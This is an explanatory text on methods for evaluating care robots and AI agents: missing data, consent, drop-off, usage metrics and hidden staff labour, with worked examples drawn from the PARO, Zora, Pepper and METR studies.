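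The CARESSES protocol specified an intention-to-treat analysis, but the published results cover only the 33 residents who finished. The two who withdrew during the sessions both had the limited robot. Leaving them out does not affect the comparison between the full robot and usual care, but it could make the combined robot group's results look better than they were if the two left because they disliked Pepper.

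In the PARO trial, Moyle and colleagues filled gaps in the staff's agitation ratings with each resident's most recent score, a method called last value carried forward. This assumes that the resident did not change after that score. They call the method conservative and think it may have hidden a difference between the groups. That is plausible, because the published agitation scores fell by 2.7 points with PARO and rose by 1.2 under usual care, and treating more residents as unchanged would pull both figures towards zero.

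The method is not always conservative, though. *Missing Data Approaches in eHealth Research* distinguishes treatments meant to improve a person's condition from those meant to slow a decline, as in Alzheimer's disease. In the second case, carrying an old score forward hides the decline. *Comparative safety and efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* warns that this can favour the treatment in dementia trials, particularly if side effects make people drop out.

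Carrying baseline scores forward for people who leave a trial can make a useless robot look helpful. Suppose a robot does nothing to reduce agitation, and everyone's agitation worsens by 6 points over six months. Soon after baseline, 30% of the robot group leave because the noise upsets them, compared with 10% of the usual-care group. If the researchers carry forward the baseline scores of those who left, the average worsening is 4.2 points with the robot and 5.4 without it. The robot appears to have prevented 1.2 points of decline, but only because more people left its group. *The impact of analytic method on interpretation of outcomes* points out that the direction of the bias is hard to predict when researchers compare groups, because it depends on what happens to the missing people in each one.

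Statistical models that use all of a resident's available scores are usually better than carrying one forward, but they assume, roughly, that people who left would have fared like similar people who stayed. Researchers can test how much this assumption matters by calculating how much worse the missing residents in the robot group would have to have fared for the conclusion to change. Deaths need separate treatment, because carrying forward the last agitation score of someone who died counts that person as alive and unchanged. A report should always give the number of deaths in each group beside the average score.

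Published trials differ in how they handle participants who die or leave. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials, includes one that analysed only the 34 people who remained after five died and one moved away. In another trial, six people died and one withdrew, but the researchers kept everyone in the analysis by estimating the missing values.

### Consent and continuing assent

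Excluding people with memory problems, as CARESSES did, simplifies consent but leaves out many of the people homes buy robots for. Moyle and colleagues included residents at all stages of dementia. They obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from next of kin for the rest. They also asked for each resident's verbal assent at every session with PARO or the toy.

Consent requires a person to understand the study and weigh it up. Assent is agreement in the moment, which someone may be able to give without remembering what the study is for. Assent has to be sought again at each session, even if a daughter signed a form a month ago, because a resident who enjoyed the robot seal on Monday may find it frightening on Wednesday. If a resident can no longer say whether they want to take part, the person running the session has to watch for behaviour such as turning away, and stop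 if they see it.

CARESSES used what its researchers call rolling consent, which let residents withdraw at any time. Researchers offered to read the documents aloud, and a resident who could not sign could agree in front of a witness. The team also telephoned people one week and three weeks after the last session to check whether they were sad at losing the robot. But residents did not consent to being nominated or screened. Papadopoulos and colleagues feared that asking would confuse some people and disappoint those they later turned down. As a result, staff decided who would hear about the study, and a resident they considered difficult had no chance to volunteer.

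When researchers respect assent, some sessions will be missed, and evaluators should record the reason for each one. The robot may still suit a resident who misses five sessions because of hospital appointments, but it probably does not suit one who refuses five times. The average number of sessions per resident does not show this difference. Researchers should also keep measuring residents who refuse sessions, if those residents agree, because they can stop using the robot without leaving the study.

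### Developers who would not work without AI

In care homes, the people most likely to refuse are often those who are too tired for the robot or dislike it. In evaluations of AI agents, by contrast, people increasingly refuse to be in the group that doesn't get an agent.

In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they completed more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly chose which of their own tasks the developers could do with AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the results.

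More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted tasks but failed to finish them when AI was forbidden, and one developer finished none of these. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

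Holding back tasks can bias the estimate even if the randomisation is perfect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps those three out of the study, METR would measure a saving of only 10%. That figure is correct for the tasks in the study, just as the CARESSES result may be correct for residents with energy to spare, but it is far too low for the developer's job as a whole.

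Unfinished tasks bias the comparison. Suppose four tasks take 5, 5, 5 and 25 hours without AI, and four similar ones take 4, 4, 4 and 12 hours with it. AI reduces the average from 10 hours to 6. If the developer gives up on the 25-hour task, the average without AI drops to 5 hours, and AI appears to slow people down by 20%. An evaluator who asked developers beforehand how long each task would take can correct for some of this bias, but not if the abandoned tasks turned out unexpectedly hard.

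The raw estimates were an 18% reduction in time for the returning developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and a 4% reduction for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were those with the highest expected gains. This argument depends on developers knowing where AI helps most, yet in the earlier trial they did not notice that it was slowing them down. Agents have improved so much since then that it is far more reasonable to expect a large saving, and the 20-hour task is hard to dismiss. Still, nobody can work out the size of the bias from the tasks that developers did submit.

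### Keeping a comparison group

METR has since tried an experiment in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold back the work that suited AI best. But the result covers only one task, and it measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, not how much longer the job would take without AI.

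METR is also looking at records of ordinary use. Its *Notes* describe an attempt to use 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains. This method needs no control group, but somebody still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent.

In a randomised encouragement design, the evaluator offers training or a free licence to a randomly chosen group and compares it with the rest. Both groups remain free to use the agent or not. Suppose 70% of the encouraged group use it and 40% of the others do, and the average task takes 9.4 hours in the first group and 10 in the second. The encouragement saved 0.6 hours per task and raised use by 30 percentage points, so the agent saved about 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 hours per task for the people who used it because of the offer. This assumes that the offer changed nothing except use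 of the agent, which would be false if the training also taught people to plan their work better. The design also needs a large sample, because the difference between the groups is only 30% of the effect on those users, and detecting it takes about 11 times as many people as detecting the full effect. The design doesn't work if everyone already uses the agent, because the offer can't increase use.

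If people do not have a system yet, the evaluator can draw lots to decide when each person or team starts using it, as New York could have done with ElliQ. People may accept a three-month wait more readily than a permanent place in the control group, and if every resident knew that a robot was coming, there would be less of the disappointment that may have affected CARESSES. The evaluator has to allow for changes over time, such as a winter flu outbreak or a new version of the agent. Once the last team has started, there is also no one left to compare against, so this design is poor at measuring effects that take a year to develop.

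For tasks that people already do with AI, evaluators may have to pay participants to work without it. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. The figure is rough because METR had a model estimate salaries from people's employer and location, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. Taken at face value, it means that half the respondents would want more than 29% extra to go without AI, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it. METR suggests making the choice real for some respondents by taking AI away from them for a month. It also expects such trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

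The form of payment matters too. Hourly pay gives developers little reason to finish a task they hate, while a fixed fee per completed task could tempt them to rush. A bonus for finishing, with a reviewer checking the quality, would address both problems. The evaluator could also choose tasks at random from the team's existing backlog, and ask developers to log every task they refuse and how long it then took with AI. Readers could see how much of the team's work the estimate leaves out, though not how long the refused tasks would have taken without AI.

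## Following use for months: novelty, drop-off and steady use

People who are paid to stay in a trial may still stop using the system. A resident can answer every questionnaire while the robot sits in a cupboard, and an employee with a licence for an AI agent may not have opened it for weeks. Drop-off is a fall in the number of people using a system, or in how much they use it, whatever the cause. An evaluator who puts drop-off down to the novelty effect, as people often do, may assume that residents got bored with a robot and reject it when it only needed a new battery.

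In one care home, residents lost interest in the ifbot, a talking robot, after about a month. This could be a novelty effect, but interest would also fade if the robot ran out of things to say or if the employee who usually started it moved to another ward. The remedy depends on the cause: new stories would help if the robot had run out of material, and training a second employee would help if the first had moved. If residents liked the robot only because it was new, nothing may help.

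### What makes use fall

Evaluators need to separate how often people use a system from how they respond when they do. In the Australian PARO trial, research assistants kept bringing the seal, so the shrinking gain in pleasure can't have come from staff forgetting about it. In an ordinary care home, residents can enjoy the robot as much as ever while nobody fetches it. If evaluators record only the number of sessions, the two situations may look the same.

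The table lists seven common causes of drop-off and the evidence that would point to each.

| Cause | Likely pattern | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fading novelty | Most people's use falls at a similar time after they first meet the system | New residents show the same early interest and the same decline |
| Faults | Use falls after a breakdown | Use recovers after the repair |
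| Exhausted content | People repeat a few activities, and sessions get shorter | Use recovers, and stays up, after the team adds songs or games |
| Loss of a keen employee | Use in one home falls suddenly | That person started most sessions, and residents still respond when someone else runs one |
| Staff turnover | Use falls slowly | Sessions per trained employee stay level while the number of trained employees falls |
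| Residents' decline | Residents stop at different times, often around an illness | Residents in stable health carry on |
| End of researchers' visits | Use falls soon after the last visit | Homes that still receive visits show no fall |

Most of this evidence is easy to collect. For each session, staff can note the date, who started the robot, which residents took part and what they did with it. Even with complete use logs, an evaluator can't tell why use fell without also knowing the dates of faults, repairs, software updates, staff departures and research visits.

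The timing of a drop in use is the most useful clue to its cause. Novelty depends on how long ago a person met the robot, whereas a flu outbreak or a software update happens on a particular date in every home. If all the homes start on the same day, nobody can tell the two kinds of cause apart. Suppose six homes start in January and six in April. If use falls in March in the first group and in June in the second, the cause is probably something that takes two months to develop, such as fading novelty or exhausted content. If use falls in June in all 12, the evaluator should find out what happened that month. Staggering the end of the researchers' visits across homes would similarly show whether the visits were keeping the robot in use.

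Fading novelty and exhausted content are harder to separate because both develop over time. The team could add new material to a randomly chosen half of the robots in the third month. If use rises only in the homes with those robots and stays up, the original content had run out. If use rises for two weeks and then falls again, the new material probably had only a novelty effect.

People who stop using a robot can also explain why, if asked soon afterwards. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) collected people's reasons for refusing or abandoning robots in a study that placed 70 of them in private homes for six months. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to take it up, and useful for them to keep using it. An evaluator who interviews only the people who gave up in the first fortnight will therefore hear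 mostly that the robot was hard to use or not enjoyable.

### More use and lower ratings in the Netherlands

The longest of the care-home studies with repeated measurements does not fit the usual pattern of early excitement followed by decline. *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes* (Huisman and Kort, 2019) followed the small humanoid Zora at 15 locations of 14 care organisations around Utrecht during 2016 and 2017. Staff could use the robot however they liked. Most used it for group exercise, songs, quizzes and dancing, and 11 of 13 organisations also tried it with one resident at a time.

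The robot took a long time to start, fell over unexpectedly, spoke unclearly and often misunderstood residents. One employee said, "Our clients have better hearing than Zora." The manufacturer and the homes fixed some problems, including poor Wi-Fi and short battery life, but in the second year staff still complained that the robot was slow to start and unreliable.

Even so, use became more regular. In 2016 staff used Zora when the occasion arose, but in 2017 most organisations used it once or twice a week. Huisman and Kort describe several changes that could explain this: staff had learned to allow for preparation time, more ready-made activities were available, and staff could start a programme with a printed code instead of typing. Almost every organisation also kept using Zora in 2017 without a subsidy, so managers had decided the robot was worth some of their organisation's money.

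Meanwhile, average ratings by the staff who used it fell on every part of the questionnaire. The table shows the five parts that used a seven-point scale.

| Staff rating (higher is better) | 2016 (19 people) | 2017 (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 2.46 |
| Ease of use | 3.58 | 3.02 |
| Ease of learning | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Satisfaction | 3.89 | 3.04 |
| Effect on residents | 4.54 | 3.71 |

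The fall in satisfaction is uncertain because the groups were so small. If we treat them as separate samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 0.1. The mix of staff who filled in questionnaires also changed, and their average age rose from 36 to 43. Still, nothing in the ratings suggests that staff used Zora more because they had come to like it better. Huisman and Kort think that staff saw the robot's potential and were frustrated by how slowly it improved.

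An evaluator who saw only the questionnaires would probably have predicted that Zora would fall out of use, while one who saw only the use figures might have reported growing enthusiasm. Use in a workplace can rise while opinions get worse, because it depends partly on what managers have paid for and scheduled.

Use "once or twice a week" was also less frequent for each department than it sounds. Huisman and Kort estimate that Zora reached 59 of about 160 departments in 13 organisations, or between four and five departments in each. If an organisation's robot went out once or twice a week and visited those departments in turn, each would have seen it every two to five weeks. A resident who missed one session might wait a month for the next. An organisation can therefore use a robot regularly while each resident sees it only occasionally, and any effect on a resident's mood or loneliness would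 come from that resident's own exposure.

The project also never tested how the homes would use the robot without support. Project leaders met every six to eight weeks, the manufacturer ran a helpdesk, and students trained on the robot visited and offered help. Staff said the meetings and the helpdesk were among the things that made Zora easier to use. Some organisations set aside working time for the robot and others did not. Comparing use between these two groups would have been a good way to find out how much staff time mattered, though homes that set time aside may also have been keener to begin with.

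### Finland after three years

A Finnish team followed up its trial of the Zora robot after most projects would have ended. Melkas (2020) describes the first phase, in which two care homes and a geriatric rehabilitation hospital used Zora for ten weeks. About 60 clients and 50 care workers took part. The observed group sessions had 5 to 20 clients and 2 to 10 staff. Ten is far more staff than a home could normally spare for a sing-along, and some were presumably there to learn or out of curiosity. Once the curiosity passes, a home has to find out whether one or two people can run the same session.

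Pekkarinen, Hennala and Melkas (2025), in *Towards Technology Domestication in a Care Organization?*, combined material from that phase, which included 27 observed sessions and 49 interviews, with seven interviews three years later. They used domestication theory, which treats adoption as the gradual process of making a technology part of everyday life. This process has a practical side (where people keep the robot and who charges it), a symbolic side (what having a robot means to them) and a cognitive side (how they learn to use it). They found factors that helped and hindered adoption, and concluded that an organisation that overlooks the obstacles is likely to get no further than unsystematic pilots.

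This conclusion is consistent with the unused robots in the Danish home. But seven interviews can only explain why people kept or dropped a robot, so we still don't know how quickly use fell or whether it stopped for a year and started again. The interviews were also limited to people still available after three years. If a quarter of staff left each year, roughly the English rate, and everyone were equally likely to leave, about 42% of the original staff would remain. Those who left might include the people who found the robot most annoying or who had championed it.

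A researcher could fill in much of the gap by phoning each home every three months to ask when staff last used the robot, who started it and where it is now. Whoever answers should go and check where it is. Even if the robot is in storage, the call produces a dated record of that, which most follow-up studies lack.

### Robot pets during the pandemic

*Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) makes the clearest claim that a care robot had no novelty effect. It describes a trial in eight Cornwall homes that began in January 2020. Four homes each received a Joy For All cat and dog, which staff could use or ignore, and the other four received theirs four months later. Bradwell and colleagues concluded that interest had lasted, based on diaries from the first four months and staff interviews after eight months.

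Some residents used the pets a great deal. Staff recorded 516 hours of interaction in the diaries, and a few residents kept a pet with them day and night. But the four homes with pets filled in the diary on only 109 days out of about 480 (four homes for 120 days each). If the blank days were like the recorded ones, each home's pets were used for about 4.7 hours a day in total. If staff left days blank because nobody had used the pets, the average was about 1.1 hours. The true figure is probably between the two, and the range is so wide that use could have dropped a lot without the diaries showing it.

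The diaries also stopped at four months, when the pandemic left staff with no time for them, so the evidence of continued use in the second half of the trial comes from interviews at the end. Staff who have watched a resident cuddle the same robot cat for months can readily tell that she still likes it, but they are less likely to remember whether five other residents gradually stopped asking for it.

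The pandemic changed how homes used the pets as well as the record-keeping. Homes stopped passing them around in groups and tended to reserve them for particular residents. Visits and outings had stopped, so a resident alone in a bedroom had much more reason to want company. The lockdown could have prolonged interest that might have faded in an ordinary spring.

The staggered start could have helped to separate these explanations, but nobody was keeping diaries from May to August, when all eight homes had pets. During that time, the first four homes were in their fifth to eighth months with the pets and the other four were in their first to fourth, all under the same pandemic. If the homes that started later had used their pets much more, that would have suggested a novelty effect. Similar use would have been good evidence against one.

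Use also depended on the pets continuing to work and the residents staying well. Of 18 pets, including two replacements, five broke. One fell into urine and three had technical faults. Within four months, 20 of the 83 residents followed individually had died, 15 of them in the homes that had pets from the start and five in the others. The researchers' enquiries suggested that the deaths were unrelated to the robots. Evaluators should remove residents from the count of possible users on the date they die, not record them as having lost interest.

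The trial's main result was also favourable. On a staff-rated scale of neuropsychiatric symptoms, scores fell by 9.6 points in the homes with pets and rose by 2.8 in the others. However, the staff knew which homes had pets, and over a third of the residents followed in those homes had died and were therefore missing from the comparison. The statistical test also treated 63 surviving residents as independent, although they lived in only eight homes. The result is encouraging, but much less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

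An earlier study found that use grew. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal diary data*, asked staff at two supported living facilities to keep diaries for six months. At first, staff brought out the robot pets for sessions of an hour or two. By the third month the pets were "present all day", and staff later described them as part of the norm. One facility bought another robot cat, which is stronger evidence than a favourable comment because it cost about £100.

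However, a pet can be present all day without anyone touching it. The two facilities also produced only 35 diary entries between them, when daily notes at one and twice-weekly notes at the other would have come to more than 200. The change in use still makes sense, because staff had to plan, start and run a session with Zora but can leave a robot cat on a resident's lap while they do other work.

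Ease of use can't be the whole explanation, because robotic cats and dogs also ended up in storage in the Danish home. The municipality had supplied that home's pets, while the two English facilities had chosen to buy theirs and the Cornish homes had agreed to take part in a trial. Staff who want a robot may keep looking for uses for it, so a home that receives one without asking may not see the same steady use.

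### Ratings that fell and then rose

Studies in private homes make it easier to follow individual users, since no care assistant decides who gets the robot. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) reports questionnaires and interviews from the 70 private homes mentioned above, collected at six points over up to six months. Average opinion of the robot fell at first and later rose. De Graaf and colleagues see this as a mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something as it grows familiar.

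*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology in domestic environments* (2018), also by de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, follows 21 participants with a Karotz, a rabbit-shaped device 30 cm tall that read out news, weather forecasts and reminders. The number interviewed shrank at almost every stage, which is another possible reason for the rise.

| Time of interview | People interviewed |
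|---|---|
| Two weeks before the robot arrived | 21 |
| Day of arrival | 21 |
| After two weeks | 18 |
| After one month | 17 |
| After two months | 13 |
| After six months | 7 |

The researchers observe that by the second month, people who had rejected the robot had left and the remaining participants were more positive about its benefits. An average rating can rise simply because unhappy participants leave. Suppose five households rate a robot 6 out of 7 and another five rate it 2, for an average of 4. If the five unhappy households drop out, the average becomes 6, although nobody has changed their mind. To show that people grew fonder of the robot, researchers have to compare each person's later rating with their earlier one, and report how those who dropped out had rated it.

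Short studies can mislead because they miss later drop-off. Between the second and sixth months, the group taking part in interviews shrank from 13 to seven, a loss of nearly half. Some of those who left may have kept using the robot rabbit and only grown tired of the research. Participants also had an incentive to stay, because those who completed both the interviews and the questionnaires could keep the device.

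Among people who stayed, use continued after the novelty faded. Two weeks after the robot arrived, remarks about novelty made up 4% of the experiences the researchers coded, and at two months there were none. Over the same period, remarks about familiarity rose from 2% to 21%, and participants began to describe regular times for listening to the radio or the weather forecast. Fading novelty is therefore poor evidence that a system is about to fail. It matters more whether people have found a regular use for the system before the excitement wears off.

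After six months, a student who had tried most of the programs said that the robot was more like a toy and that it eventually became boring. This suggests she lost interest at least partly because she was running out of new programs, which the manufacturer could have addressed, and not only because the novelty had worn off.

Once a habit forms, people also become worse at reporting it. *Robots in the Wild* describes a study in which researchers gave Roomba robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 visits over six months. They needed special methods to learn about routines that people no longer noticed. Someone who usually presses a button on her way out in the morning may not remember whether she did so four or six times last week. Use logs can record the number without household visits, which may remind people to use the robot.

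Logs don't record why somebody used a robot. Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2022), in *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, combined logs with the accounts of older adults who had robots at home for one month to a year. Guilt was among the feelings that affected whether people used the robots. A log would record a session someone started out of guilt in the same way as one they had looked forward to, so an evaluator who sees steady use still has to ask people what they get out of it.

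A three-year study of companion robots in homes in Hangzhou, China, began in 2026. If it records use throughout, it could show whether habits people form in the first six months last for years.

### How to plot use

An evaluator with complete logs can still draw the wrong conclusion by dividing by the wrong number of people. In an invented example, a care group trains 100 staff to use a system that helps them write notes.

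| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Staff trained | 100 | 100 |
| Active users | 60 | 30 |
| Minutes per active user per week | 20 | 35 |
| Total minutes per week | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| Minutes per trained person per week | 12 | 10.5 |

Minutes per active user rose by 75%, but the number of users halved and total use fell by an eighth. A manager whose report showed only the first figure would probably buy more licences.

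The 75% rise may not mean that anyone used the system more. Suppose the 30 people who stayed had each used it for 35 minutes a week from the start, and the 30 who left had each used it for five. Their combined total in the first month would be 1,050 + 150 = 1,200 minutes, as in the table, and the average would have risen only because the light users left. Alternatively, all 60 might have started at 20 minutes, and the 30 who stayed might have found more uses for the system. In the first case, the managers should find out why half the users used it so little. In the second, they should ask the remaining 30 what uses they found, and show the others.

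The summary figures can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to follow individuals. A simple chart has one row per person and one column per week, with each square shaded by minutes of use. This makes it easy to see occasional users, people who stopped suddenly and whole teams that stopped together. For a larger group, the evaluator can draw separate lines for people who were light, moderate and heavy users in the first month.

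A report should contain at least two curves, one showing the percentage of all trained staff who used the system each week and the other showing total use. The evaluator should define an active user before looking at the data. A definition that counts one accidental click will overstate how many staff use the system, while a threshold of an hour a week will leave out people who use it briefly but often.

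New users can hide drop-off in a count of active users for as long as there are people left to recruit. Thirty active users in the sixth month could be 30 of the original 60, or 15 of them and 15 people who started later. In the second case, three-quarters of the original users have stopped. Drawing a separate curve for the people who started in each month shows the difference. It also helps to identify a novelty effect, which would make each group's use fall a similar time after starting.

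When staff leave, evaluators have to decide whether to keep counting them in the 100. If 12 trained employees have left by the sixth month, the 30 remaining users are 30% of the people trained but 34% of those still employed. The first percentage is relevant to someone deciding whether to pay for another round of training, while the second is better for finding out whether current staff want the system. A home also needs to count use by untrained new employees, who may have learned the system from colleagues. Otherwise it may wrongly conclude that the system is falling out of use.

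The evaluator should mark faults, updates, staff departures and the last research visit on the same chart. Days without data should appear as gaps, because a line that falls to zero when logging fails will look like drop-off. Each home also needs its own line, because an average can hide differences between homes. A 20% fall in use across ten homes could mean that two homes stopped completely and the other eight did not change.

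Measurement should continue after the researchers have left. Three months without visits, training sessions or reminders would be a reasonable minimum for a care home, because it gives staff time to go on holiday, forget the password and decide whether to ask for a new one. The evaluator can collect logs remotely during that time, but should tell staff beforehand. Checking on the robot in person would interfere with the test, which is meant to show whether staff keep using it without visits.

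### AI assistants that change during the study

Drop-off from an AI agent has most of the same causes, but the agent may also change several times during a study. If the developer releases a better model in July, use may rise both among people who started in March and among those who started in June. An evaluator who averages use by time since each person started would spread that rise across different months of use, and might conclude that people take some months to learn the agent. The logs should therefore record the model version as well as the date and the user.

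Use can also fall for good reasons. An employee might use an agent to clear a backlog of 300 unsorted documents and then have no more work for it. Another might learn to give clearer instructions and finish in 10 minutes a task that used to take 30. Minutes of use are a particularly poor measure for agents, because an agent can run for hours while the user does something else. The number of tasks people give the agent and the share of its results they keep are better measures of whether it is still helping.

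As in care homes, average use can hide very different patterns. In the Los Angeles trial of AI scribes, doctors used each product in about a third of visits. A third of the doctors may have used it all the time, in which case the hospital could save money by buying fewer licences. Or every doctor may have used it for the kind of visit it handled best, in which case it would be wrong to take any licences away.

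Support can change how people use software even when the software stays the same. In a 2025 study in Kenya, the clinic operator Penda Health tested an AI assistant that alerted clinicians to possible mistakes. The clinicians responded differently to the alerts when they received active support in using the assistant. An evaluation done only before this support began could have understated what the assistant was able to do. Results from the supported period alone would reflect both the assistant and the support, just as the German trial's results reflected both Pepper and two researchers.

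To find out whether the support is still necessary, an operator could withdraw it from a randomly chosen half of its clinics and keep recording how clinicians respond. If the response stays the same, clinicians have formed a habit and the operator can spend the money elsewhere. If it falls, the support is part of the assistant's cost.

The share of alerts that clinicians act on is also hard to interpret. Suppose they receive 100 alerts in the first month and act on 60, then receive 50 in the sixth month and act on 25. The share has fallen from 60% to 50%, perhaps because clinicians have grown indifferent. But they may have learned to avoid mistakes that would have triggered the missing 50 alerts, in which case their patients are better off. Or they may have learned to write notes in a way that avoids triggering alerts, which would help no one. The logs would look the same whether clinicians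 were making fewer mistakes or only avoiding alerts. Independent doctors could tell the difference by checking a random sample of visits from each month for mistakes, without knowing the month of each visit or whether the assistant had raised an alert.

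## Counting staff work, workarounds and cost

A log can show that a robot ran for an hour, but it won't record the work of the care assistant who charged it, carried it upstairs, wiped it down and collected it afterwards. Many homes buy robots to save labour, and an evaluator who leaves out this work may conclude that a robot saves time when the work has only moved to someone else or increased.

### Three robots in one Japanese home

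The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, which he calls Sakura, while it tried out three robots: PARO, Pepper and a lifting device called Hug. The home had 80 residents, with an average age of 89, and 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time. Each trial lasted six weeks, according to Allison's (2024) review of Wright's book *Robots Won’t Save Japan*.

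Staff rejected the lifting robot Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, even though lifting seemed to be the task they would most want help with. They lifted residents by hand, and more than 80% of staff had back pain, as Wright says in *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation with Jason Danely. But they wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one care worker objected to moving residents "like a piece of luggage". Hundt (2024) mentions in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, that the robot left less room for the joking and gossip that usually go with a lift. Hug was also awkward to use because staff had to bring it to the resident before each lift, and it blocked corridors.

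A short delay matters in a task that staff repeat all day. Allison gives an average of 400 lifts a day, presumably for the whole home. That fits with Marshall (2023), who says in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan* that residents who need lifting need it eight times a day, so 400 lifts would mean 50 such residents. If fetching and positioning Hug added two minutes to every lift, the home would need about 13 more hours of staff time a day. Fewer back injuries might be worth that, but they would take months or years to show up in the sick-leave records, so a six-week trial could measure the added time but not Hug's main benefit.

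One resident, Ito, became so attached to the robot seal PARO that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought PARO was good for her, while others worried that it was making her dementia worse by drawing her away from everyone else. Hundt argues that the seal may have helped Ito more than the staff or Wright recognised, because she may have wanted quiet and PARO gave her a reason to leave a noisy room. This is hard to check because the book includes little about how residents saw the robots. Strong attachments can also create work. Wright cites a case elsewhere in which staff reorganised their routines because a PARO user needed closer observation.

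Pepper led exercise routines. The manager wanted it to sing local songs or the national anthem, but staff could not choose what the trial model sang. According to Marshall, residents got little out of any of the robots unless staff joined in. That had not changed when a columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) watched Pepper lead a class in another Japanese facility while a human handler did the same exercises beside it.

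After the trials, the manager decided that none of the robots had saved enough time. Staff also had to clean, store, update and move them, and the machines were expensive. Wright doesn't think the staff were against technology. They already kept records on tablets, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job that care workers disliked. Wright also interviewed people at several other Japanese homes that had bought care robots, and found substantial evidence that the homes had largely stopped using them within a few months.

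Six weeks may have been too short to judge time savings, because most new equipment slows people down at first. The Dutch homes with Zora needed about a year to settle into regular use. But staff objected to lifting people by machine because it conflicted with their idea of good care, and more practice with Hug might not have changed that.

### An hour a day with Pepper

*Care Workers Making Use of Robots* (Carros, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2022) describes how care workers used Pepper in a care home over three months. The German research team had earlier run sessions with the robot itself. Care workers used Pepper for an average of one hour and seven minutes a day, mostly with one resident at a time. It did little to reduce their workload, though the researchers saw other benefits and thought it could improve the quality of care.

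Using Pepper for an hour and seven minutes a day adds up to nearly eight hours a week. If a care worker stayed with the resident throughout, the home used about a full working day of staff time on Pepper each week. If she could start it and leave, it may have freed most of that day for other work. The figure for use is the same either way, so an evaluator has to record how long staff were present. A manager might be willing to pay for eight hours of individual attention to residents, but should then describe the robot as an activity rather than a way to save labour.

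### Telepresence robots in Canada

Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, interviewed 22 staff at four care homes and a hospital in British Columbia. All had worked with Double, a telepresence robot. Staff using a tablet had to fetch it and log the family on, but a rehabilitation assistant said that putting Double in a patient's room took 30 seconds of the morning if everything was running properly.

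Relatives had trouble driving the robot back to its charger, so its battery was sometimes flat when they next called, and staff had to help. Poor Wi-Fi cut off conversations, and people knocked the robot out of its dock in cramped shared rooms. One coordinator usually stayed for the first ten minutes of a call, rather than 30 seconds.

Most of this work fell to a few people. An assistant at one home estimated that 80% of the staff did not know how the robot worked. At another, a supervisor said that she and a colleague checked it when they were on duty, but nobody did so at weekends or after hours. A third home solved its charging problem when a manager agreed to put the robot in the care plan, which made charging an official task.

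The researchers also ran staff training sessions with quizzes, prizes and bubble tea, checked in regularly, wrote guides for families and published a newsletter with photographs of staff. All of this may be worth the money, but it belongs in the cost of the robot. Ren and colleagues also warn that the staff who agreed to interviews had had good experiences, and two of the researchers worked at the sites as champions of the robot. The interviews therefore probably understate the trouble the robot caused.

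### Expected savings in the Netherlands

A report can easily make expected savings look like findings. Zuurbier and Smaling (2025), in *Healthcare professionals’ experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care*, interviewed seven people at two Dutch organisations, one for people with dementia and one for people with intellectual disabilities. SARA is a robot that plays music and videos, runs quizzes and demonstrates exercises. All seven thought it could save time in future. Only some said it already did, after an initial period when it took up time. The study did not measure the time saved or taken up.

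A team manager made the most enthusiastic comment about workload, comparing SARA to an electric bicycle. She and her director of operations each rated their satisfaction at 8 out of 10. A nursing assistant in the same organisation gave it 6 and said that colleagues uncomfortable with technology tended to avoid it. Three people are too few to show that managers and care workers see robots differently, but evaluators should report the two groups' answers separately in case they do.

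SARA also did work that nobody had been doing. Physiotherapists wanted residents to practise certain movements every day, but staff never had time to help, so they uploaded videos of the exercises to the robot. Residents may have benefited, but staff saved no time and had to spend some uploading the videos. Evaluators should therefore count the time a robot saves on existing tasks separately from the extra care it provides.

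### Barriers that recur

Poor Wi-Fi and patchy training appear in both the Canadian and the Dutch interviews, and in the review by Koh and colleagues, which collected barriers from 53 studies of social robots. The table shows how many studies the review cites for some of the barriers.

| Barrier | Studies |
|---|---|
| Problems with sound or speech | 17 |
| Unreliable functions | 13 |
| Poor network connection | 10 |
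| Complicated functions | 8 |
| Lack of staff, time or training | 5 |
| Existing care work took priority | 3 |

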